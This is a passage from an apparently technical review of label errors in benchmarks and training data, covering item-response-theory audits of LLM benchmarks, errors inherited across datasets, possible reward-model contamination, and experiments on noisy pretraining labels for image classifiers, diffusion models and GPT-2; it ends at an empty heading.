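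It takes less work to check a random sample of the questions that models pass, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. None of their 60 questions was flagged, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448 questions that every model answered correctly. This limit assumes that the auditor would recognise a wrong key. Claude Opus 5.5 may well accept an answer that twelve other language models accepted, so people would need to check the sample. When experts checked unflagged ImageNet photographs in the 2021 audit, the estimated error rate more than tripled.

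Selection can also favour the model whose failures determine which questions to audit. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. The audit removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but kept questions with a wrong key if GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched that key, even if Fable 5 had answered correctly. A gap of three points on 116 questions could easily be chance, though this kind of selection would also favour GPT-5.6-Sol.

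## Seven language-model benchmarks: finding wrong labels from 114 models' answers

Finding label errors by reading each question requires a judge who can solve it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for label errors using only a table of which models matched the answer key on which items.

The table covers 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of these test knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). The other four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, test how well a model judges replies to a prompt. Each item in these four has two or four replies, and the label marks the one that counts as best.

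### The four-parameter curve

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question. In the four-parameter version, the probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models. The floor c is the probability for a very weak model, often close to the chance of guessing right, and the ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between c and d, and the discrimination a sets how steep the curve is. As before, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

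On a hard item with a correct key, strong models match the key more often than weak ones. With c = 0.25, d = 1, a = 2 and b = 1, a model of ability −1 matches it 26% of the time and a model of ability 2 matches it 91% of the time. On a mislabelled item, stronger models choose the right answer more often, so they match the key less often. If d is 0 and the other values stay the same, the weaker model matches the key 25% of the time and the stronger one 3% of the time.

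Each model's ability also has to be estimated using the answer keys, some of which are wrong. Land and Bikel therefore estimated ability from only the 16,300 items on which models' results agreed reasonably well with their accuracy on the rest of the same subset. They then kept the abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of 19,164 items. Skipping the initial selection lowered precision among the 200 most suspect items from 95% to 92%.

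### Comparing a ceiling of 0 with a ceiling of 1

The fitted ceiling is a poor score for ranking items. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, so it barely separates the items within each group. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. One mislabelled item in RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models clearly matched its key less often than weaker ones.

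Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice, once with d = 0 and once with d = 1, and calculate

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive score flags the item. This flagged the RewardBench 2 item, while a hard MATH item with a correct key got a negative score.

Suppose eight models answer an item. Two of the four weak models match the key, and none of the four strong ones do. With d = 0, the curve can drop from 0.5 for the weak models to 0 for the strong ones, so ℓ = (4 ln 0.5)/8 = −0.347. With d = 1, the curve cannot fall as ability rises, so the best fit is flat at 0.25, the overall share of matches, which gives ℓ = (2 ln 0.25 + 6 ln 0.75)/8 = −0.562. The score is about 0.22, so the item is suspect. If all four strong models had matched the key, the two values would swap and the score would be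 about −0.22.

### Precision and the source of the verdicts

The score flagged 874 items. The table compares it with simpler ways of ranking the same items.

| Ranking | Wrong labels, top 100 | Wrong labels, top 200 | Wrong or subjective labels, top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Lowest fitted ceiling | 95% | 87% | 73.8% |
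| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

In the top 200, the curve's advantage over the ten strongest models is only seven items (190 against 183), so most of the signal comes from knowing which models are strong. The curve also needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but it fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

GPT-5.4 gave the verdicts behind these figures. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, then judged whether the label was correct, wrong or subjective. The 95% therefore measures how often one strong model agreed with the other strong models whose disagreement with the key had given the item its high score. If they all make the same mistake, a false alarm can count as a confirmed error. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking,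 so its own answers are not responsible for the result, but the remaining models may still share its biases. The columns for wrong labels also leave out items that GPT-5.4 called subjective, so a person reading the full list will find a smaller share of clear errors.

Land and Bikel read all 522 items outside GPQA that scored above 0.05, though the precision figures do not use this review. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes defended the answer key when no single answer was best. It could also miss errors, as with a prompt that asked for at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The preferred reply had seven and a rejected one had eight, but GPT-5.4 accepted the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

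In an earlier study of the same kind, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if a total score measures ability, models that get one item right should tend to get other items right too. They ranked items by how weakly models' results on each one correlated with their results on the rest of the test. Human reviewers, most of them experts in the subject, then checked the 50 most suspect items in each of nine benchmarks. The highest precision on any benchmark was 84%.

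That figure is not directly comparable with 95%, because the benchmarks differ and Truong and colleagues also counted grader errors. Grader errors and wrong answer keys cannot be told apart in a table of right and wrong answers. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### False alarms and missed errors

Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. Two experts had validated each GPQA question, so Land and Bikel assumed that all of its keys were correct. Six of the 165 questions were flagged anyway, one of them in the top 200. On these questions, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a label error. (Some of the six keys may really be wrong, since Land and Bikel did not recheck them.)

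RM-Bench raises a bigger doubt, because 374 of the 522 items in the manual review came from it. The benchmark tests whether a judge prefers style to substance. Its hard items pair a concise, good reply with a longer, better formatted one that contains a flaw. In the hard chat subset, 32% of the fitted items were flagged. If strong models are biased towards detailed replies, they will reject correct labels on these items, and GPT-5.4 may do the same.

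Land and Bikel argue that many of the concise replies are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The preferred reply only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one includes a working program. Other cases are less clear. One recipe's planted flaw was calling opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken curry, a soup, and Land and Bikel judged the example's label subjective.

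The method also misses many errors. GPT-5.4 judged the labels wrong or subjective on 81% of flagged items and 3% of unflagged ones, which implies that the method finds a little over half of such labels. The fit excluded another 1,685 items because every generative model gave the same answer. That answer matched the key on nearly all of them but contradicted it on 27. Land and Bikel checked those 27 by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and five subjective.

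### Errors copied from one benchmark to another

Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones, and Land and Bikel traced several wrong labels back to their sources. A GSM8K problem says that Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150, because the reference solution has Nancy eating one apple a day. The multiple-choice version keeps 150 as the key and does not offer 240 as an option.

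GSM8K has more wrong answer keys than the method found. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the keys of 1,000 of its test problems with answers from OpenAI's o3 and found 11 wrong keys and nine ambiguous questions. At that rate, about 14 of the 1,317 multiple-choice items should have wrong keys, but the method flagged only five. The conversion to multiple choice or the filtering before the fit may have removed some errors, but the method probably missed others.

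A longer chain begins with SciBench, a set of university science problems. One problem asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path, and SciBench has the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, includes a ten-option version of the SciBench problem, but its answer key has 198.7. JudgeBench then used that key to choose between two replies from GPT-4o. The replies gave 198.7 and 202.7, both wrong, but JudgeBench labels the first as correct.

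Conversion can also introduce an error that was not in the source. A question in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the answer marked correct is that they induce apoptosis (programmed cell death). MMLU-Pro added more options, including one in which the cell bursts as the virus multiplies. Land and Bikel consider that answer equally defensible, but JudgeBench inherited a label that treats it as wrong.

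In some benchmarks, one wrong source label can lead to many wrong items. RM-Bench, for example, makes three versions of each reply in different styles and combines them into several items. Four of the 27 items on which every generative model's answer differed from the key are versions of a single fraction problem. The 200 most suspect items may therefore contain far fewer than 200 separate mistakes.

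Correcting a dataset can introduce new errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) compared their corrections with those in MMLU-Redux, an expert revision of part of MMLU, on 100 mathematics questions. The two sets differed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Image labels spread in the same way. POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture, takes its answers from MSCOCO's object labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck these answers. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, often because the picture showed a similar object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. After correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place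 among 17 models by average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

The evidence from ImageNet is less direct. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They then examined six later test sets that use ImageNet's classes. On images where two dissimilar models agreed, their answer contradicted the label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often in the later sets as in ImageNet. But they used their corrected labels for ImageNet and the original labels for the later sets, so the ratio does not show that copying made the errors more common. The later sets also mostly contain new images, some chosen to be difficult. New images can inherit ImageNet's confusing class definitions, but not the wrong label of a particular ImageNet photograph.

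### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

The 114 models included six reward models. A reward model predicts how much people will like a reply, and developers use its scores to train other models. One of the six, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, matched the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. On the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the reward models did not match wrong keys unusually often.

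Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The first is accidental contamination, where benchmark items or their labels were in the training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, gathered from over 40 public sources. The second is over-optimisation for particular benchmarks. Even without copying any items, developers may create training data that resembles a public benchmark, or choose the model version that scores best on it. Skywork-Reward-V2 led other open reward models on seven benchmarks, including all four preference benchmarks in this study.

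*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in the first generation's training data may have overlapped with RewardBench. The developers removed the contaminated pairs they had identified, but a checking script still found 445 contaminated prompts in the cleaned version, which later became the starting data for V2. The first-generation models scored higher after retraining on the cleaned data, so the overlap had not obviously helped them. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, and we cannot tell from models' answers alone which of the two explanations is right.

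Part of the gap could also be legitimate. Liu and colleagues designed V2 to resist stylistic bias, and most of the manually reviewed items came from RM-Bench, which tests for that bias. Where a concise RM-Bench reply really is better, V2 would be right to agree with the label and the other models would be wrong. This cannot explain agreement with plainly wrong labels, so a fairer test would compare the reward models only on the errors that people confirmed.

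### Near-unanimous disagreement about images

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) used a simpler rule on questions about whether an object is in a picture. Out of about 21,900 questions, they selected the 837 on which at least 27 of 30 vision-language models contradicted the label. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at each picture without seeing the label or the models' answers. It judged 722 labels (86%) wrong and 107 unclear. In a random sample of questions, it judged six labels wrong out of the 218 it could decide (3%).

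A person checked a small sample under the same conditions. Among the cases the person could decide, 24 of 27 flagged errors were real, as were all eight from POPE, and one of 14 unflagged labels was wrong. The signal therefore carries over to images, at least for easy questions. The rule doesn't account for the models' ability, but this matters less when nearly every model should know the answer. It could still fail where a scene misleads all the models, for instance by suggesting an object that is absent.

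As in the language benchmarks, recall was much lower than precision. Mohammad and Younis estimate that 8.5% of POPE's labels are wrong, but they found only 296 errors in 9,000 questions (3.3%) using the rule. The rest of the estimate comes from five errors among 92 random questions from POPE and similar test sets, so it is very uncertain. Neuhaus and Hein found that 5.5% of POPE's "yes" and "no" labels combined were wrong and another 9% were ambiguous.

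## Image models pretrained on deliberately wrong labels

Developers usually pretrain a foundation model once and then reuse it for many tasks, so flaws in the pretraining data could affect all of those tasks. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, call this problem catastrophic inheritance. But in the main controlled experiment on label errors, adding a few per cent of random errors to the pretraining labels slightly improved results on some later tasks and worsened them on others.

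### Catastrophic inheritance

The term covers any harm that passes from flawed pretraining data to later uses of a model. Besides wrong labels, the flaws include duplicates, test questions that leaked into the training data, too few examples of rare subjects, and toxic content. In one example, a student asked an AI tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes.

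Chen and colleagues expect this harm to persist because web datasets are too large for anyone to find every flaw, companies often keep their data secret, and few users can afford to retrain a model. Fine-tuning may also hide a flaw without removing it.

Their position paper has no experiments of its own. Its formula for catastrophic inheritance lists what the harm depends on (the data, model and training methods at both stages) but does not predict how large the harm will be. For label errors, the paper relies mainly on an experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The position paper's four authors all worked on that experiment too.

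This line of research is called "noisy model learning", a name introduced with the experiment. Most research on label noise is about how to train a good model on a dataset with errors. In noisy model learning, somebody else has already pretrained the model on such a dataset, and the aim is to find out how the errors affect later tasks and what a user can do about them without retraining.

### The experiment

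Chen and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in two ways. In one, it learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, after the researchers had randomly changed some labels to other classes. In the other, it learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does, on the 15 million pairs in YFCC15M, after they had swapped some captions. The noise rates were 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%.

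They then froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its output, a test called linear probing. The downstream labels were the original ones, so any difference between the networks had to come from pretraining.

Chen and colleagues used fourteen datasets for the in-domain tasks, including pets, cars, satellite images and tissue slides. "In-domain" means that the classifier's training and test images come from the same dataset, even if, like satellite images, they look nothing like most of ImageNet. In the out-of-domain tests, the classifier learned from one kind of image and was tested on the same classes in another. DomainNet, for example, has photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art of the same objects, and they trained the classifier on the photographs or the sketches and tested it on the other styles. They also tested the caption-trained networks on six variants of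 ImageNet.

The 0% condition used the datasets as published, which already contain errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that, among rechecked images from 625 ImageNet classes, about 5% have no correct ImageNet label and roughly 40% have several. These rates may differ in the training labels, since Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet's training and validation images are distributed differently. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding random errors to imperfect labels, and cannot show the effect of removing the errors already there.

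### Small gains and steady losses

In a follow-up, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with ViT-B-16, a transformer, and added a second set of captions, for about 27 million image-caption pairs in total. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet itself, which the caption-trained networks classified zero-shot.

| Noise rate | ResNet-50, class labels | ViT-B-16, class labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B-16, captions |
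|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96% | 78.70% | 32.64% | 45.43% |
| 5% | 79.18% | 78.13% | 30.86% | 44.10% |
| 10% | 78.61% | 77.19% | 29.54% | 43.22% |
| 20% | 76.27% | 74.67% | 27.72% | 40.48% |
| 30% | 73.11% | 68.12% | 26.53% | 38.57% |

Every added error rate lowered accuracy on ImageNet. With class labels, the transformer lost 10.6 points at 30% noise and ResNet-50 lost 6.9.

On the 14 in-domain datasets, by contrast, average accuracy was highest with networks pretrained at 5% or 10% noise and was lower at higher noise rates. This held for both architectures and both kinds of pretraining.

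However, the gain was small and depended on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small two-layer network (MLP), average accuracy with ImageNet pretraining was 73.96% at 0% noise, 73.97% at 5% and 73.13% at 10%. With caption pretraining, it was 66.11%, 66.19% and 65.93%. The follow-up also tested two object detectors and two segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, all built on ResNet-50. At 5% noise, average precision rose by 0.1 points for three of these models and by 0.5 for the fourth. The follow-up repeated the linear probing with three random seeds but reports results for only one pretrained network per noise rate, so a difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance.

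Out-of-domain accuracy fell at 5% noise and kept falling as the rate rose. On DomainNet, classifiers built on the network pretrained with 5% noise did better than those built on the 0% network when tested on new images in the style they had learned from, but the same classifiers did worse on the other styles. The tasks and classes were the same in both tests, so the change of style must account for the difference. A developer who tests a pretrained model only on images like those used to adapt it could therefore miss the harm, or even conclude that the noisier model is better.

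### Singular values and transfer

To explain these results, Chen and colleagues examined the features, the numbers the frozen network outputs for each image. For M images and D features, these numbers form an M × D table. Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, and each singular value σᵢ measures the strength of one pattern. One pattern dominates the features if its singular value is much larger than the rest, while nearly equal values mean the features vary in many different ways.

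Chen and colleagues summarise the singular values with two numbers. Singular value entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread:

SVE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

The "largest singular value ratio" depends only on the strongest pattern:

LSVR = −log(σ₁ / Σσⱼ).

Despite its name, LSVR rises when the largest singular value's share falls, because its formula has a minus sign. The table applies both formulas to two invented sets of singular values, using natural logarithms.

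| Singular values | Share of the largest | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 1.28 | 0.92 |

Adding noise in pretraining raised both numbers, as did moving from the first row to the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network uses extra dimensions to fit the wrong labels. A few extra dimensions give the downstream classifier more features to use, but at higher noise rates they mostly store memorised errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the out-of-domain losses to the weakening of the strongest pattern, which earlier research had linked to how well features transfer.

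The networks compared differed only in their pretraining labels, so the experiment shows that label noise changed both the features and the accuracy. The evidence that the change in features caused the change in accuracy is correlational. Out-of-domain accuracy fell as LSVR rose, but anything else that changes steadily with the noise rate would show the same relationship with accuracy.

The evidence for SVE as an explanation is weaker still. SVE kept rising after in-domain accuracy had started to fall, so rising SVE would have to explain both the gain in accuracy and the later loss. Replacing the linear classifier with an MLP also tended to raise in-domain F1 scores while lowering the SVE of the transformed features, which is the opposite of what the explanation would suggest.

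### NMTune

Chen and colleagues used this analysis to design a repair called NMTune. It leaves the pretrained network frozen, passes its features F through an MLP to produce new features Z, and trains the MLP and a classifier to minimise

L = L_CE + 0.01 (L_MSE + L_COV + L_SVD).

L_CE is the usual classification loss. L_MSE keeps Z close to F so that the MLP preserves what the network learned in pretraining. L_COV penalises correlations between features, which should raise SVE. L_SVD equals −σ₁/Σσⱼ, so minimising it strengthens the largest pattern and lowers LSVR.

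On the 14 in-domain tasks, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with 0% label noise reached 73.96% accuracy with a plain MLP and 75.06% with NMTune. With 10% noise, the figures were 73.13% and 74.27%. The gap between the two networks hardly changed, from 0.83 points with the MLP to 0.79 with NMTune. With caption pretraining, it grew from 0.18 to 0.39 points. On these tasks, NMTune seems to improve classifier training in general more than it corrects for label noise. Out of domain, however, Chen and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap between the 0% and 5% networks.

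They also tested the three added terms separately. L_COV alone raised accuracy at 0% noise from 73.96% to 74.41%, while L_SVD alone lowered it to 72.21%. This somewhat supports the idea that spreading out the features helps in-domain. L_SVD is meant to improve transfer, which the published comparison does not test because it covers only in-domain tasks.

Chen and colleagues then applied NMTune to large public models whose pretraining data is known to contain errors.

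| Model and pretraining data | In-domain: linear | MLP | NMTune | Out-of-domain: linear | MLP | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, JFT-300M | 76.72% | 76.87% | 77.63% | 44.13% | 45.95% | 46.84% |
| ResNetv2-152x2, ImageNet-21K | 77.51% | 77.58% | 78.43% | 40.82% | 41.73% | 42.42% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21K | 81.91% | 82.51% | 84.16% | 50.88% | 51.21% | 52.35% |
| ConvNext-L, LAION-2B | 88.86% | 88.53% | 89.48% | 66.86% | 68.43% | 70.30% |
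| ViT-L, LAION-2B | 86.85% | 87.23% | 88.57% | 66.89% | 69.50% | 70.47% |

NMTune had the highest average in every row, beating the MLP by 0.7 to 1.9 points. It also scored highest on four language models, though on OpenAI's text-embedding service most of the improvement over a linear classifier came from the MLP. Out-of-domain scores on that service were 44.1 with the linear classifier, 51.3 with the MLP and 53.5 with NMTune. None of these models has a counterpart pretrained on clean data, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from undoing the effects of noise.

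NMTune takes little more compute to train than a plain MLP. It did worse than a linear classifier on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with four of the five models. When the downstream labels were also noisy, it helped at low noise rates but did worse than a linear classifier above about 40%. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) instead makes CLIP itself unlearn mismatched pairs, which requires access to the model's parameters.

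### When the pretrained network can change

A frozen network cannot correct anything it learned in pretraining, so linear probing may exaggerate the effect of noise. In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains small modules inside the network, and full fine-tuning, which updates all of its parameters. The pattern stayed the same, but the gains and losses shrank as more of the network could change. After full fine-tuning, the differences between the ResNet-50 networks were no longer prominent, but a clear gap remained for ViT-B-16. *Good Enough?* (2025) likewise found that, for medical scans, label quality in pretraining mattered little after fine-tuning on clean labels.

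According to the follow-up's abstract, slight noise "always" harms out-of-domain performance, whatever the tuning method. But the ResNet-50 result suggests that the harm can become too small to matter when a user has enough good data and can update the whole network. Users who can only reach a model through an online service cannot update the whole network.

Most of the added errors were random. Chen and colleagues also tested changing labels only in ImageNet classes that correspond to classes in CIFAR-100. Out-of-domain accuracy again fell at every noise rate. A little noise still improved in-domain accuracy, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 began to fall at a lower noise rate than accuracy on unrelated tasks such as recognising food. These errors still don't imitate the mistakes people make on particular photographs.

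The largest dataset in either study had about 27 million pairs, compared with about two billion in LAION-2B. Both studies also pretrained only models that learn from labels or captions. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) extends the question to language models, which learn from the text itself.

### Classifiers that tolerate far more noise

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, found much less damage on ImageNet. They trained a ViT-Base, a transformer of similar size, and accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1% when half the labels were wrong. When they doubled the training time, so that the network saw as many correct labels as before, accuracy rose to 74.8%. On a smaller dataset, with only 100 of ImageNet's classes, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% even with longer training. Peng and Jin conclude that enough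 correct labels can outweigh many random errors.

The difference from the follow-up, where ViT-B-16 lost 10.6 points at 30% noise, may come from how the errors were made. Peng and Jin describe adding errors dynamically during training. If this means a new label is drawn each time an image is used, the network also gets the correct label about half the time. With fixed errors, it gets the same wrong label for an image on every pass and can memorise it. Their test also covers only ImageNet accuracy, so it does not contradict the finding that noise harms transfer to other styles of image.

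Peng and Jin also compared uniform noise with a simple kind of systematic noise, in which every wrong label is the class after the correct one on a list. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, systematic | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
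| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

Systematic noise did no more damage than uniform noise when up to 23% of the labels were wrong. At 50% systematic noise, accuracy collapsed, because half of the images in each class then share the same wrong label and nothing in the data indicates which of the two labels is right. Uniform noise spreads the wrong labels over all the other classes, so the correct label remains by far the most common.

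The share of errors within each class may therefore matter more than the overall noise rate. The two can differ widely, as they did for letters in the scanned tobacco documents.

### Image generators

An image generator takes a label or caption as input and produces an image. A diffusion model does this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the label or caption. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 50 diffusion models on ImageNet and on the captioned images of CC3M, with up to 20% of the class labels flipped or captions swapped.

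Models pretrained with up to 7.5% noise generally produced more varied images and scored better on FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). At higher noise rates, most scores worsened, though some were still better than with no added noise. The advantage of slight noise persisted after the researchers adapted the models to follow outlines or object masks.

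Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about a toy dataset in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The data has d dimensions, class k has n_k examples, and a random shift of size γ perturbs the class embedding. If γ is small enough, the shift brings the generated distribution closer to the true one, reducing the squared Wasserstein distance between them by at least the order of γ²d/n_k. The shift keeps the model from merely reproducing its training examples, which is a greater risk when a class has few of them. However, the theorem covers only small shifts in the embedding of the correct class, and a flipped label is a much larger change.

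The same shifts also work in practice, without any wrong labels. Adding random numbers to the class or caption embeddings during training lowered FID from 9.44 to 6.91 for an ImageNet model and from 19.85 to 17.93 for a CC3M model. On ImageNet, the best perturbation gave a lower FID than any tested rate of wrong labels, so developers who want the benefit of slight noise have no reason to leave errors in their data.

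FID can also miss the main harm done by wrong labels. Peng and Jin trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and used a separate classifier to check whether each generated image showed the requested class. With 9% of the training labels wrong, the share of images that matched the request fell from 94.1% to 84.2%, while FID barely changed, from 3.49 to 3.68. With half of the labels wrong, only 40.6% of the images matched, and FID was still 3.62. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot detect when a request for a dog produces a cat.

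This may explain part of the disagreement about ImageNet, where Chen and colleagues relied mostly on measures that do not test whether an image shows the requested class. It does not explain their results with captions, because there they also used a CLIP-based score of how well each image fits its text, and slight noise improved that score. Their models also used guidance, which strengthens the influence of the class or caption during generation and may reduce mismatches.

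At much higher noise rates, ordinary training is not the best option. In *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025), a noise-resistant method beat ordinary training for class-conditional models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every noise rate tested, with 20% to 80% of the labels changed at random. Many developers try to improve the captions instead. According to *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024), leading image generators were already trained on captions rewritten by vision-language models, which can introduce systematic errors of their own.

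## Language models pretrained on corrupted text

Random gibberish in pretraining text usually does little harm to a language model. Wrong answers may still do harm, because they follow ordinary questions, whereas gibberish mostly follows more gibberish.

### Labels in ordinary text

In pretraining, a language model reads a stretch of text, called the prefix, and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The token that actually comes next serves as the label, so the text has no separate labels. Pretraining is therefore a classification task with one class for each token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 classes for OpenAI's GPT-2. The loss is the same as in loss ranking, averaged over all tokens.

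If the label is whatever the author wrote, a false sentence contains no label errors. The term "label error" only makes sense for text if the true label is the correct answer, whatever the document says.

Annotated datasets can easily end up in pretraining text. Researchers publish them as plain files, and websites post exam questions with their answers. A crawler that saves these pages also saves any wrong labels they contain. Each label is a token or two at the end of a normal question, so a filter that looks for spam or garbled text is unlikely to reject the page.

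### Random tokens in GPT-2's training data

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, making about 100 of them more common than the rest, to imitate the garbage that crawlers collect from broken pages. They added this noise to the training set as separate text, in proportions of 1%, 5% or 20%.

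Loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise in the pretraining data and by about 1% with 20% noise. If a model's loss is 2.90, a 1% increase lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 5.5% to 5.3%. After 100,000 training steps, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters had a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without noise.

Some of the increase arises because the small models trained on noisy data read less clean text, since all the small models trained for the same number of steps. The gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues allowed for this. The shortage was mild, as even the model with 20% noise read the clean text about 20 times, compared with about 25 times for training on the original dataset.

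### The mixture model

Ru and colleagues describe the noisy training data as a mixture of two sources:

P_m = αP_n + (1 − α)P_c.

P_c, P_n and P_m give the probability of a prefix x followed by a token w in clean text, in noise and in the mixture of the two, and α is the share of noise in the mixture.

Suppose that no prefix occurs in both sources. Whatever follows a clean prefix in the training data must then come from clean text, so P_m(w | x) = P_c(w | x), and the noise does not change the best prediction. The loss also splits into two separate parts:

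L(P_m) = αL(P_n) + (1 − α)L(P_c).

A model with unlimited capacity could minimise both parts of the loss at once. In a real model, fitting the noise can still hurt performance by leaving fewer parameters for the clean text.

The rest of the proof shows that random tokens compete weakly. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a clean-trained model gives to the next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose the model can raise p_n by ε/k only by lowering p_c by ε. If

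α ≤ kp_n / (p_c + kp_n),

this trade never reduces the total loss, so the best model ignores the noise. Random tokens are almost unpredictable, which makes k large, because a big sacrifice on clean text gains very little on noise. With p_c = 0.055 and p_n = 0.00002 (a uniform guess over the vocabulary), k would have to be at least about 145 for the condition to hold at 5% noise, and about 690 at 20%. Above the threshold, noise does affect the best model, but the effect stays small while k is large.

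The assumption about prefixes cannot hold exactly, since a single random token may also begin a normal sentence. But a prefix of a few random tokens will almost never occur in real text.

### Accuracy on later tasks

Ru and colleagues tested downstream performance by freezing each model and training a classifier on its output, as in the image experiments. The four tasks were two versions of film-review sentiment, customer-review sentiment and the topics of newsgroup posts. They also tested a model trained with 5% "Gaussian" noise, which drew token numbers from a narrow bell curve and so repeated a small part of the vocabulary. The table gives average accuracy.

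| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% uniform | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% uniform | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% uniform | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Uniform noise made no visible difference, even at 20%. The only clear drop came with Gaussian noise and a linear classifier, and it disappeared with the MLP. The features of the model pretrained with Gaussian noise apparently still contained the necessary information, but in a form a linear classifier could not use as well.

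The Gaussian model also had a lower loss on clean text than the model with 5% uniform noise, as the theory predicts for noise that is easier to learn. Ru and colleagues rightly conclude that pretraining loss alone does not determine downstream accuracy. But they pretrained only one small model for each kind of noise, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

The proposed repair adds small random changes to the frozen features and trains the classifier so that these changes hardly affect its gradients (the directions in which training adjusts it). With linear classifiers, this raised average accuracy by 0.89 points for the Gaussian model and by 0.69 points for the model with no added noise. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better classifier training in general, as with NMTune on images.

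### When gibberish does harm

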